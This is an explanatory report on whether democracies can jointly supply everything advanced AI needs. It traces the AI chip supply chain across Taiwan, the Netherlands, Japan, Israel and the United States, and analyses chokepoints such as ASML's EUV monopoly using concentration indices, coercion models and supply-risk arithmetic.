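# Can democracies build a full AI ecosystem together? The chokepoints in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, Israel and the United States

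## How an AI chip is made and where

Advanced AI models are trained and run on AI accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic involved. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. No country makes accelerators alone. American companies design most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the processors, using circuit-printing machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Japanese firms supply many of the other tools and materials, and engineers in Israel design networking chips that join thousands of accelerators into one computer. Outside this group, South Korea makes most of the fast memory that accelerators need, and China refines many of the minerals.

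Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, Israel and the United States (called "the five economies" here because Taiwan's status is disputed) are all democracies, and each depends on what the others supply. China claims Taiwan and competes with the United States in AI, so governments have begun to ask whether democracies could supply everything AI needs among themselves. Pax Silica, a US-led grouping launched in December 2025, is one attempt to do so. Alternatively, each country could move as much of the work as it can inside its own borders.

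Even the United States lacks much of the chip supply chain. Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025) puts the US share at 51% of chip design, 68% of design software and licensed designs, and 47% of manufacturing equipment, but only 10% of wafer fabrication and 3% of assembly, testing and packaging. *Silicon Triangle* (Diamond, Ellis and Schell, 2023), a study of chips and Taiwan's security, found that no country has a fully autonomous chip supply chain. An industry executive told the study's working group that the inputs of a typical finished chip may cross national borders hundreds of times.

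### From order to data centre

Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is a useful example. Nvidia (2026) announced in November that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter. Buyers, usually cloud companies, order it by the rack, a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator that holds 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 central processors. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes an accelerator's processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon, about 16 weeks before shipment, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before. Adding factory capacity takes longer. Under an agreement announced in November 2026, the Taiwanese firm Kinsus will more than triple the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia for one component, with the full increase targeted for the third quarter of 2028.

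The first step is design, in which engineers describe in code what the chip should do. Electronic design automation (EDA) software turns that description into a circuit of billions of transistors, arranges and wires them, and checks the result against the rules of the factory that will make the chip. Designers also license ready-made blocks, such as processor cores and memory interfaces, from other firms. Specialists use the finished layout file to make masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit. Nvidia does its design work from Santa Clara, California, and gets its EDA software from a small group of suppliers. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026), a survey by Taiwan's representative in Singapore, names Cadence, Synopsys and Mentor Graphics. All three are based in the United States, though Mentor belongs to Germany's Siemens.

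Besides the GPU, a Vera Rubin system needs a data-processing unit and three networking components, which Nvidia developed in Israel, according to the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. Globes' *Nvidia’s advantage is in connectivity born in Israel* traces the team behind them to Mellanox, an Israeli company that Nvidia bought in 2020 for $6.9 billion. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's rival Google develops its accelerators with the American firm Broadcom, and Annapurna Labs, a subsidiary of another rival, Amazon, gets outside design help from Marvell, also American, and Taiwan's Alchip.

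The layout then goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. Nvidia uses TSMC, whose main plants are in Taiwan. TSMC starts with a blank wafer, a polished disc of silicon 300 millimetres across, and builds the circuit on it layer by layer. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, lists the steps for each layer in *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Mexico*. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats it with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. Lithography projects the mask's pattern onto the resist, and etching cuts that pattern into the film below. Ion implantation shoots charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. Then the resist comes off, polishing flattens the surface, and the next layer begins. The early layers form the transistors, and the later ones form the wiring above them.

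Besides the wafer, this stage uses specialised gases, cleaning and etching chemicals, and polishing slurries. Diamond and colleagues note that the most sophisticated machines come mainly from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The finished wafer leaves the fab (the fabrication plant) with several dozen large processor dies on it, some of which do not work. Testers press fine probes against the contacts of each die to find the faulty ones before expensive memory is attached. They test again after packaging. King Yuan Electronics, a Taiwanese company, does much of this testing for Nvidia and is expanding into the United States.

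In a separate process, memory makers produce ordinary memory chips, thin them, stack them and connect them vertically to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM in South Korea, and the American company Micron makes it in Taiwan and Japan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*. In *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'*, 박 (2026) reported on December 2 that Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month. At eight stacks per GPU, 1,000 racks need 576,000 stacks of the newest HBM.

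Advanced packaging joins processor and memory into what is usually called an accelerator. In TSMC's version, called CoWoS, the processor dies and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring. The interposer sits on a substrate, which spreads thousands of tiny contacts far enough apart to connect to a circuit board. Nvidia buys substrates from Kinsus in Taiwan, Ibiden in Japan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea. TSMC does all its CoWoS work in Taiwan. Nvidia is also paying for extra packaging capacity at Siliconware Precision Industries, another Taiwanese firm, and at the American company Amkor, which is expanding in Arizona and South Korea.

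The last factory stage is server assembly. Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount accelerators on boards, slide the boards into trays, and fit the trays into racks with cooling, power supplies and network cables. Nvidia says that rack components for its Vera Rubin platform come from 25 factory sites and are brought together in Taiwan. In May, Nvidia (2026) said the whole platform draws on more than 350 factories in 30 countries. These figures come from Nvidia's own promotional announcements and count cable makers alongside processor makers. Most of those factories would be far easier to replace than TSMC.

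### Why the work spread across borders

Until the 1980s, chip companies usually designed and made their own chips. Some, such as Intel and Samsung, still do, and are known as integrated device manufacturers. TSMC, founded in 1987, made chips for any customer and sold none of its own. This allowed companies to enter the business without owning a chip factory, or "fab". Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Broadcom are all "fabless" companies, which design chips and have others make them.

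The split between design and fabrication made sense because they need such different amounts of capital. By the OECD's figures, design accounts for about half of the value added in the chip supply chain and needs relatively little equipment, while fabrication takes nearly two-thirds of the industry's capital spending. *Strengthening a Transnational Semiconductor Industry*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the 2022 US subsidy law, put the price of a cutting-edge fab at more than $12 billion. Such a fab loses money quickly when idle. A foundry can keep it busy by pooling orders from many customers, while few design houses could fill it with their own products.

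Rising equipment costs also favour bigger plants. The OECD's *The chip landscape*, which maps the world's fabs, puts the average capacity of plants for advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) at 72,000 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month, compared with 47,000 for older logic. Memory companies never separated design from manufacturing as logic companies did, because they compete on scale with standard products.

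Wages and subsidies had a good deal to do with foundries being in Asia, though nothing in the process required them to be there. Packaging and testing moved to Asia partly because labour was cheaper, according to Tung. Governments also paid companies to build fabs. CSIS cites a study in which 10 of 11 countries with major chip industries used some form of subsidy, and notes that the US federal government did not. American companies kept about half of the world's chip sales, but Diamond and colleagues report that the US share of world fabrication fell from 37% in the 1990s to 12%.

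Chipmakers tend to keep building where they have built before, because that is where they can most easily find the specialised builders, nearby suppliers and officials who know how to license a new fab. The OECD suggests this as one possible reason why domestic companies own most of the capacity in the largest chipmaking economies. It also helps explain why subsidies alone do not bring chipmaking back quickly.

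### Old and new chips, owners and locations

"Leading edge" means the most advanced chipmaking processes in volume production at a given time. At the end of 2026, these are roughly the processes called 3 nanometres and below. Such names once matched the size of features on the chip. According to the OECD, names below about 14 nanometres reflect new transistor structures and marketing more than smaller features. Accelerators, phone processors and server processors use processes of 5 nanometres or less, for which a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML sells.

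Older processes are still in heavy use. Microcontrollers often come from 28- or 40-nanometre lines, and many power-management chips come from lines of 90 nanometres and above. An AI data centre needs plenty of power-management chips, because every processor in it depends on them to regulate its electricity supply.

In the OECD's data, China has the most capacity for older logic chips, with 4.23 million wafers a month against Taiwan's 2.48 million. Taiwan leads in advanced logic, which the OECD defines broadly as anything under 20 nanometres, with 1.55 million, followed by the United States with 0.84 million and China with 0.39 million. These numbers are rough because the OECD counts a fab's full capacity once for every type of chip it can make, but the ranking is clear enough. A country's share of total chip capacity is therefore a poor guide to its place in AI.

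It is also easy to confuse a company's nationality with the location of its plants. Micron is American, but its HBM comes from Taiwan and Japan. At the end of 2022, US chipmakers had 56% of their wafer capacity abroad, according to Evertiq's *More than 50% of US-owned IC fab capacity exists overseas*. STMicroelectronics is even harder to place because it is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its legal headquarters in Switzerland and has its fabs in Singapore, France and Italy. Most commercial databases list it as Swiss or Italian.

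A government can often give orders to a company under its jurisdiction even about plants abroad, but an earthquake or a blockade stops a plant whoever owns it. For example, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes wafers near Phoenix, Arizona, for Blackwell, the previous generation of accelerators from the American company Nvidia. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of July 2026, every die from those wafers went about 7,000 miles to Taiwan to be packaged with memory that no plant in the United States makes. Some of the finished accelerators will return to new assembly plants in Texas. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore hold up the accelerators even though their wafers are made in the United States. The plants in Arizona and Indiana that are meant to do this packaging domestically are due to start production in 2028 at the earliest.

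### What a full AI ecosystem would have to include

Chips are only part of what AI needs. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on supply chains, treats AI as a stack of inputs in which models depend on compute (the processing capacity available to train and run them), compute depends on chips, and chips depend on electricity and refined minerals. On this view, a full AI ecosystem is everything needed to build and run advanced AI, from minerals, tools and chips to data centres, electricity and models, and the security that protects them.

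Whether democracies can build one together is really three questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

- **Coverage:** do democracies jointly have at least one supplier for every step? For the chip itself they come close. South Korea is a democracy too, and even without it Micron's plants in Taiwan and Japan make some HBM.
- **Independence:** can they do it without non-democracies? This is much harder. China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, and the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) expects mainland China and Taiwan to keep the largest share of assembly, testing and packaging capacity.
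- **Resilience:** would the arrangement survive a shock, such as a war, an earthquake or an export ban?

A coalition can have a supplier for every step of chipmaking and still lack resilience. ASML is the only supplier of EUV lithography machines, so no one could take over if it stopped. Fabs also can't easily replace one another. The OECD finds that a plant optimised for analog or power chips cannot produce advanced logic or memory, so spare capacity in a friendly country helps only if it suits the type of chip needed.

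## What makes a supplier a chokepoint

A supplier is a chokepoint if its buyers cannot replace it in the time they can wait. ASML clearly qualifies, because no other company makes EUV lithography machines. Other suppliers are harder to judge. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and whether Nvidia could manage without one of them depends on how much more the other two could produce, and how soon.

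### Measuring concentration

Economists usually start with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which measures how concentrated a market is. It squares each supplier's share, adds up the squares and multiplies by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

If three firms hold 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the squares of those shares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which add up to 0.38, so the HHI is 3,800. A single supplier would score 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score, here about 2.6. US competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

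Regulators now routinely use the index to review mergers, but it began as a measure of national power, as Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) point out in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced it in 1945 in a book on how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours.

Akimitsu applies the index to each layer of the AI supply chain:

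| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers with the same HHI | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model usage | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Traffic on one platform |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 | Analysts' revenue estimates |
| EDA software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 | Analysts' estimates |
| HBM | about 57% (one firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 | Analysts' estimates |
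| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 | Analysts' estimates |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 | US government statistics |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Sole supplier |

Competition authorities focus mostly on models and cloud computing, which are the least concentrated layers. They also have little power over the most concentrated ones. Only one company makes EUV machines, for example, and the authorities can't create a second, although they can block a merger between two cloud companies.

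The figures date from July 2026 and vary considerably in quality. The gallium figure is among the most reliable because the US Geological Survey publishes production by country. The figures for cloud, EDA, memory and packaging come from market-research firms, whose estimates change from quarter to quarter. The score for models is a snapshot of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, so it leaves out users who go to those companies directly.

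All the scores are also minimums, because sources often group small suppliers as "other" and Akimitsu does not square their combined share. The omission makes little difference at the top of the scale. TSMC's 90% share of advanced packaging gives 8,100 by itself, and the score would rise only to 8,200 if a single rival held the other 10%.

At several steps, one or a few suppliers hold most of the market but not all of it. One firm supplies 86% of AI accelerators, and five firms make 90% of silicon wafers. Akimitsu lists Taiwan's 92% share of leading-edge fabrication among 2025 market figures but takes it from a 2021 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. TSMC has since begun making advanced wafers in Arizona.

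Whether one counts firms or countries matters more. In the table, the gallium score is calculated by country and the packaging score by firm. Counting firms makes sense for risks such as fire or bankruptcy, which usually stop one company, but a government can stop every company under its authority at once. The three leading EDA suppliers all operate from the United States, so a buyer worried about American export rules should treat them as one supplier. Their combined 74% share then gives a score of at least 5,476 instead of 2,030.

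### Why market share is not enough

A supplier with 90% of a market has little power if its customers can easily go elsewhere. Clayton and colleagues therefore define a choke point as an input where one country controls a dominant share and the target has difficulty finding alternatives. They argue that most industries are not strategic by this test.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put both conditions into one formula. Suppose a foreign power withholds everything it controls of some type of import. The effective cost of that type of import then rises by a factor of

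(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here ω is the share of imports that the foreign power controls. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between foreign sources, and the formula requires it to be above 1. If σ is 2, losing 85% of supply multiplies the cost by 6.7, and losing 95% multiplies it by 20. If σ is 6, the value the paper uses for goods and non-financial services as a whole, the same losses multiply the cost by only 1.5 and 1.8. The HHI captures little of this, because going from 85% to 95% raises it by only a quarter, from about 7,200 to 9,000, however easily buyers can switch.

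Clayton and colleagues conclude that a small alternative supplier can remove much of a dominant supplier's leverage. Even a provider with 10% of the world market may be enough for a medium-sized economy to resist pressure. Their main example is financial services, and the conclusion only partly applies to chips. A payment system can probably take on new customers fairly quickly, but a foundry with a tenth of TSMC's capacity could not add Nvidia's orders to its existing ones, though it might have room for a small country's most urgent needs.

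The formula also assumes that buyers have had time to rearrange their purchases. In the first months after a cutoff, they have fewer options, so the damage is greater. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, names four factors besides market share that matter here: switching costs, inventories, the time needed to approve a new supplier, and the time needed to build new capacity.

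Chip designers can't easily switch EDA suppliers, because the software, the libraries of ready-made circuits, the engineers' skills and the foundry's process specifications all have to work together. EDA is therefore harder to replace than one would expect from its modest HHI.

Whether losing a supplier stops production depends partly on how long a fab's stocks last compared with how long it takes to approve a replacement. If a fab has three months' supply of a cleaning chemical when its only approved supplier shuts down, and another company's version takes nine months to test and approve, the fab stands idle for six months. If the fab had already approved that company, and the company had spare capacity, the fab would have lost no production. The market shares, and so the HHI, could be identical in both cases.

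Building capacity usually takes longest. Even Kinsus, an established supplier with a committed buyer, needs nearly two years for the expansion it has agreed with Nvidia. A newcomer would also have to develop the process and win customers' approval.

### Price rises and lost supply

Some of the hardest inputs to replace cost very little. Gallium, whose export China has restricted, is a negligible part of the cost of a finished chip. Marciniak writes that a cheap chemical can also hold up production if it must meet very strict purity standards and customers take a long time to approve it.

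A little algebra shows why the danger with such inputs is losing them, and not paying more for them. Suppose a chip costs C to make and uses a quantity x of an input whose price is p. The input's share of the cost is θ = px / C. If the price goes up by Δp and the factory keeps using the same amount, the chip's cost goes up by xΔp. As a fraction of the original cost, that is

xΔp / C = θ × (Δp / p)

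The percentage rise in the chip's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. Akimitsu states the same result for small changes as ∂ln C / ∂ln p = θ, where C is the chip's cost, p is the input's price and θ is the input's share.

If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost and its price rises tenfold, the chip becomes 0.9% more expensive. For a chip that costs $10,000, the cost of the input rises from $10 to $100, and the total comes to $10,090. This is an upper limit, because the factory would look for ways to use less of the input. But if the factory needs the input for every chip and can't get any, it can't make any $10,000 chips, even though each needs only $10 worth of the input at the original price.

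This input makes up so little of a chip's cost that its price would have to rise about a thousandfold to double that cost. Chipmakers can therefore outbid most other users in a partial shortage. They are in serious trouble only if supply disappears almost completely or a government bars sales to them in particular.

Cheap inputs are also cheap to stockpile. A year's supply of this one would cost 0.1% of the factory's annual chipmaking costs, assuming the material doesn't degrade in storage. Stockpiling finished accelerators is much less attractive because they are expensive and, as Marciniak notes, lose value quickly as better ones come out.

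### When a government can use a chokepoint

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) use the term "weaponized interdependence" for the way governments can turn economic dependence into a weapon. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines it as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

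In Farrell and Newman's account, chokepoints start with ordinary business decisions. Companies look for efficiency, and customers prefer suppliers that others already use, so trade and information come to flow through a few hubs. Governments with authority over those hubs can then watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or deny others access (the "chokepoint effect"). For chips, denial of access is the bigger concern.

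A government can deny access to a network only if several conditions hold. The network must have only a few hubs. The world oil market, for instance, has too many buyers and sellers to have a single point of control. The government also needs legal or physical authority over the hub, along with laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. If several states share control of the hubs, they may have to act together.

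Farrell and Newman show why laws and agencies matter by comparing international finance with the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment instructions for about 11,000 financial institutions. The European Union has authority over it, but European financial regulation is so fragmented that the EU could use this power only when its member states agreed unanimously on sanctions. The United States has a Treasury office that enforces sanctions, and it could pressure foreign banks that needed access to the American financial system. On the internet, the United States could collect huge amounts of data from the hubs on its territory, but it had no suitable legal means of making American internet companies cut other countries off.

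The article's conditions apply quite directly to chips, although it is mainly about finance and the internet and mentions supply chains only briefly. The Dutch government has authority over ASML and can stop it from exporting a machine. ASML depends on specialised suppliers of optics, lasers and electronics, so governments with authority over those suppliers have some influence too. Taiwan's government has authority over TSMC, but TSMC needs foreign machines, software and materials to operate.

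A government that cuts off a trading partner also hurts its own companies, so leverage depends on which side would lose more. *Economic Power in International Trade* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) estimates these losses by simulating a break in trade for each of the 3,160 possible pairs of 80 economies. In the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to the size of its economy. The United States lost proportionally less than each of its 79 partners. Canada and Mexico would each lose about a tenth of their economic activity in a break with the United States, which would lose about 1% or less.

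These estimates are too coarse to capture a chokepoint such as EUV lithography, because the model divides each economy into only 50 industries. It also assumes that buyers can replace part of a lost supply from other sellers, but only one company sells EUV machines. So the Netherlands can be the weaker side in trade with the United States overall and still control a machine that American chipmakers can't do without. If it withheld the machine, the United States could retaliate across many other industries. That may be one reason for a small country to be cautious about using its chokepoint, even when it has the legal power to.

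Leverage also tends to weaken once a country uses it. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States first cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE from its suppliers, China's government began to reconsider the country's reliance on foreign chipmakers. Clayton and colleagues, who used language models to analyse companies' earnings calls and analysts' reports, found that Chinese firms responded to American chip controls by spending more on domestic research and development. A country considering a cutoff has to weigh the immediate damage against the chance that the target will build a replacement.

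### How risks add up along a chain

A chokepoint can also fail by accident. In an invented example, a chain has six steps, all of which have to work. One step has a 10% chance of failing in any given year, and the other five have a 1% chance each. A backup does the most good at the step most likely to fail.

If the failures are independent, the chance that every step works is 0.90 × 0.99⁵, or 85.6%. The chain therefore has a 14.4% chance of failing, mostly because of the weak step.

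Suppose that buyers approve a second source for the weak step, and that it is as risky as the first and can carry the full load. The step then fails only if both sources fail in the same year, which has a probability of 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. The risk for the whole chain falls to 5.9%. Adding a second source at one of the strong steps instead would lower the risk only to 13.6%. The backup at the weak step removes ten times as much risk, so it would be worth paying up to ten times as much for it. Even backing up all five strong steps would leave the chain with a 10% risk.

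The calculation treats every failure as total and ignores stocks and the length of the stoppage. More seriously, it assumes that failures are independent. Suppose both sources at the weak step are in the same earthquake zone. Each still has a 10% risk, including a 5% chance every year of an event that stops both. The chance of losing both is now about 5.3% instead of 1%, and the second source lowers the chain's risk only to 9.9%. If the two sources share all their risks, the chain's risk stays at 14.4%.

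Among Nvidia's packaging suppliers, Siliconware, in Taiwan, could help after a fire at one of TSMC's packaging plants, but a blockade of the island would stop deliveries from both companies. Amkor's planned capacity in Arizona and South Korea could help in either case, as long as it could still get processors and memory. Marciniak similarly argues that a second chip designer adds little security if it uses the same foundry as the first.

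Different steps can also share risks. If one event tends to stop several steps together, their failures overlap and the chain fails in fewer years. With each step's risk unchanged, the probability that the chain fails in a given year could fall from 14.4% to as low as 10%. But each failure is harder to recover from, since several steps have to restart before anything can ship. During a blockade of Taiwan, buyers with a second source for only one of fabrication, packaging and rack assembly would still have to wait for the other two.

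## Lithography, tools and materials in the Netherlands and Japan

ASML assembles its EUV machines in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven in the southern Netherlands. Japanese firms lead in dozens of narrower products, from light-sensitive chemicals to the insulating film inside an accelerator's substrate, though none has a monopoly as famous as ASML's. Advanced fabs need suppliers from both countries. Typically, a machine from Tokyo Electron coats each wafer with resist, passes it directly to ASML's machine for printing, and takes it back for developing.

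### How an EUV machine prints a circuit

In deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, light shines through a transparent mask and a stack of lenses, which shrink the pattern on its way to the wafer. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses.

To make the light, a generator fires droplets of molten tin, each thinner than a human hair, into a vacuum chamber about 50,000 times a second. One laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, and a stronger pulse turns the disc into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. A curved mirror collects this light and focuses it into the rest of the machine, while a flow of hydrogen keeps most of the tin off the mirror.

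Further mirrors shape the beam and direct it at the mask, which is also a mirror, with a light-absorbing pattern on top. A last set of mirrors shrinks the reflected pattern to a quarter of its size and focuses it on the resist. The mask and the wafer move in step, so a narrow band of light sweeps across one small area of the wafer. Then the machine moves to the next area.

Each mirror in an EUV machine has dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, but still reflects only about 70% of the EUV light that reaches it. After ten reflections, about 2.8% of the light is left (0.7¹⁰). The resist needs a certain dose of light, so a weaker source makes the machine slower. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source, which it says took 25 years of engineering.

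ASML's standard EUV model, the NXE:3800E, can process 220 wafers an hour, 37% more than the previous model, according to the *Strategic report* in ASML's 2025 annual report. If one of these machines runs 80% of the time and a chip needs EUV for 20 of its layers, the machine can complete about 77,000 wafers a year (220 × 24 × 365 × 0.8 / 20). A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month would need eight such machines, and more in practice, because difficult layers take longer to expose than the rated speed assumes.

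### What the machines can print

The Rayleigh criterion gives the smallest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern of parallel lines, so it is roughly the width of a line. The numerical aperture (NA) describes how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else that engineers can improve, such as the angle of the light, the shapes on the mask and the resist. With k₁ at 0.3, a demanding but realistic value, the results are:

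| Machine | Wavelength | NA | Smallest half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm |
| Standard EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7 nm |

A thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer lets immersion machines reach an NA above 1. Engineers can't lower k₁ much further, because its theoretical minimum for a single exposure is 0.25. Even at that limit, an immersion machine couldn't print anything finer than 36 nanometres. The switch to EUV cut the wavelength by a factor of 14, so EUV prints much finer lines even though its mirrors have a far lower NA than the best DUV lenses.

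High-NA machines also have drawbacks. The depth over which an image stays sharp falls with the square of the NA. At 0.55 it is 36% of what it is at 0.33, so the wafer has to be flatter and the resist thinner. High-NA optics also expose half the area at once, about 430 square millimetres instead of 860. The biggest accelerator dies measure around 800 square millimetres, so their designers would have to split them into smaller dies or join two exposures very precisely. Today's accelerators depend on the standard machines, and ASML expects High-NA machines to start supporting volume production in 2027.

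### Getting more out of older machines

Chipmakers can print finer patterns with immersion DUV by splitting the pattern over several exposures. A standard EUV machine can print lines with a half-pitch of 15 nanometres in one exposure. An immersion machine could print every third line, then fill in the others with two more exposures. Each time, the fab has to coat the wafer with resist again, expose it through a different mask, develop it and etch it.

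Another method makes several lines from one exposure. The fab prints a line, deposits a thin film on both sides and removes the original, leaving two thinner lines. Repeating the process gives four lines and, in principle, shrinks a 43-nanometre pattern to about 11 nanometres. But the method makes only simple, regular lines, so the fab needs extra exposures to cut them into a useful circuit.

All this takes more masks, machines and time, and it produces more faulty chips because every exposure has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres. In an invented example, a chip has 20 critical layers, and each needs four passes with immersion DUV or one with EUV. DUV therefore needs 60 more passes than EUV. If each extra pass ruins 1% of the chips, only 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, survive, before counting any other losses.

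IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese engineers have nevertheless used repeated patterning to make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators, at higher cost and with lower yields. Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. Without EUV, advanced chips are expensive and scarce but still possible to make. A government that cares more about supply than profit may accept the cost, which is partly why the MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would also restrict DUV machines and their servicing.

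Repeated patterning would be a poor backup for democracies if they lost ASML, because ASML also makes most of the world's immersion DUV machines. Its main DUV rivals are the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, and of the two, only Nikon sells immersion machines. A leading-edge fab needs both EUV and DUV machines, because DUV prints many of the less demanding layers even in advanced chips.

### Why ASML has no EUV rival

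EUV took so long to develop that most companies gave up or never seriously tried. American national laboratories and chipmakers did much of the early research in the 1990s. Nikon built prototypes but never brought a production machine to market. In 2012, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, the customers most able to support a competitor to ASML, bought shares in the company and helped pay for its research. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 and shipped the first system for high-volume manufacturing in 2018.

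ASML designs and assembles the machine but relies on suppliers for most of the parts and modules. It has about 5,100 suppliers in all. Zeiss SMT, in Germany, makes the mirrors, whose surfaces have to be smooth to within a fraction of a nanometre. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that hits the tin. The light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013. A competitor would have to find or create equivalents of Zeiss and many less famous suppliers, because it couldn't just order the same parts.

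The Dutch monopoly therefore also depends on Germany and the United States. If Zeiss stopped making mirrors, ASML would soon have to stop delivering machines. ASML warns in its annual report that suppliers may be unable or unwilling to pay for the research that new machines need, and says it has sometimes had to fund that research itself.

The market for EUV machines is probably too small for two companies. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025 and spent €4.7 billion on research and development across all its products, according to the *Financial performance* section of its annual report. A newcomer would have to spend heavily for a decade or more to compete, and half of 2025's sales would have been only 24 machines. Meanwhile, ASML would keep improving its own machines with data from customers' fabs. China is the only country with a strong enough motive to try regardless of profit, and it has its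 own EUV programme.

Customers also need ASML after they buy a machine. Its engineers work in or near customers' fabs, where they update the software and replace parts that wear out, such as the mirror that faces the tin plasma. Servicing and upgrades brought in €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of ASML's sales. A new competitor would need a similar service network before a chipmaker could trust it with a fab that costs tens of billions of dollars.

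ASML is a monopoly supplier, but it depends on a few large customers. The largest accounted for 24% of its sales in 2025, and the top two for 38%. ASML therefore has good reason not to cut any of them off unless a government orders it to.

### Output, prices and orders

ASML can't currently build machines as fast as its customers want them. In July 2026, it estimated that it could build around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines that year (ASML, 2026). It planned to increase both capacities by 30% in 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring standard EUV capacity to about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028.

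By October, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected that even the supply planned for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers had expressed interest in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030. *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter* (Nordqvist, 2026) points out that such interest is not a completed sale, and that customers' forecasts can still change before delivery. ASML expects sales of €44 to €45 billion for 2026, up from €32.7 billion in 2025. It expects EUV sales to grow by more than 45%, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高，部分客户就2029至2030年设备采购表达意向* (2026).

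ASML doesn't publish a price list, but its accounts show roughly what the machines cost. It sold 48 EUV machines in 2025 for about €11.6 billion, an average of about €240 million each. That average includes four High-NA machines, which cost considerably more. Prices are also rising. In the call recorded in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*, ASML said that EUV sales grew 39% in 2025 because it sold more machines and charged significantly higher prices. The number of machines rose only 9%, from 44 to 48, so the average price must have risen by about 27%. Most of the standard machines sold that year were the faster NXE:3800E, so customers also got more output from each one.

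ASML's latest published order backlog, for the end of 2025, was €38.8 billion, including €25.5 billion for EUV, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*. In its January results, ASML (2026) defines backlog as the value of system orders for which it has accepted written authorisation but not yet recorded a sale. At €240 million each, the EUV orders would be for about 105 machines, or roughly a year and a half of production at the 2026 rate. A chipmaker that placed a new order in January 2026 might therefore have had to wait well into 2027, unless ASML moved it up the queue.

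Upgrades are a faster way to add capacity. ASML can convert some of the machines already in fabs to the NXE:3800E's specifications. At rated speeds, upgrading 100 machines of the previous model would add as much capacity as 37 more of them, without new buildings. But as Nordqvist notes, a faster lithography machine helps only if the rest of the fab can keep up. Servicing and upgrades brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

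### What Japan supplies

Japan's share of world chip production fell from 50% in 1990 to about 10%, according to Teece and Linden's chapter *US Allies, Partners, and Friends* in *Silicon Triangle*. Its suppliers of tools and materials kept their market share much better. Japan had 32% of the market for chipmaking equipment in 2019. It also had about 30% of the market for materials overall, but Japanese firms made most of the world's photoresist and held at least 60% of the market in about seventy other advanced materials.

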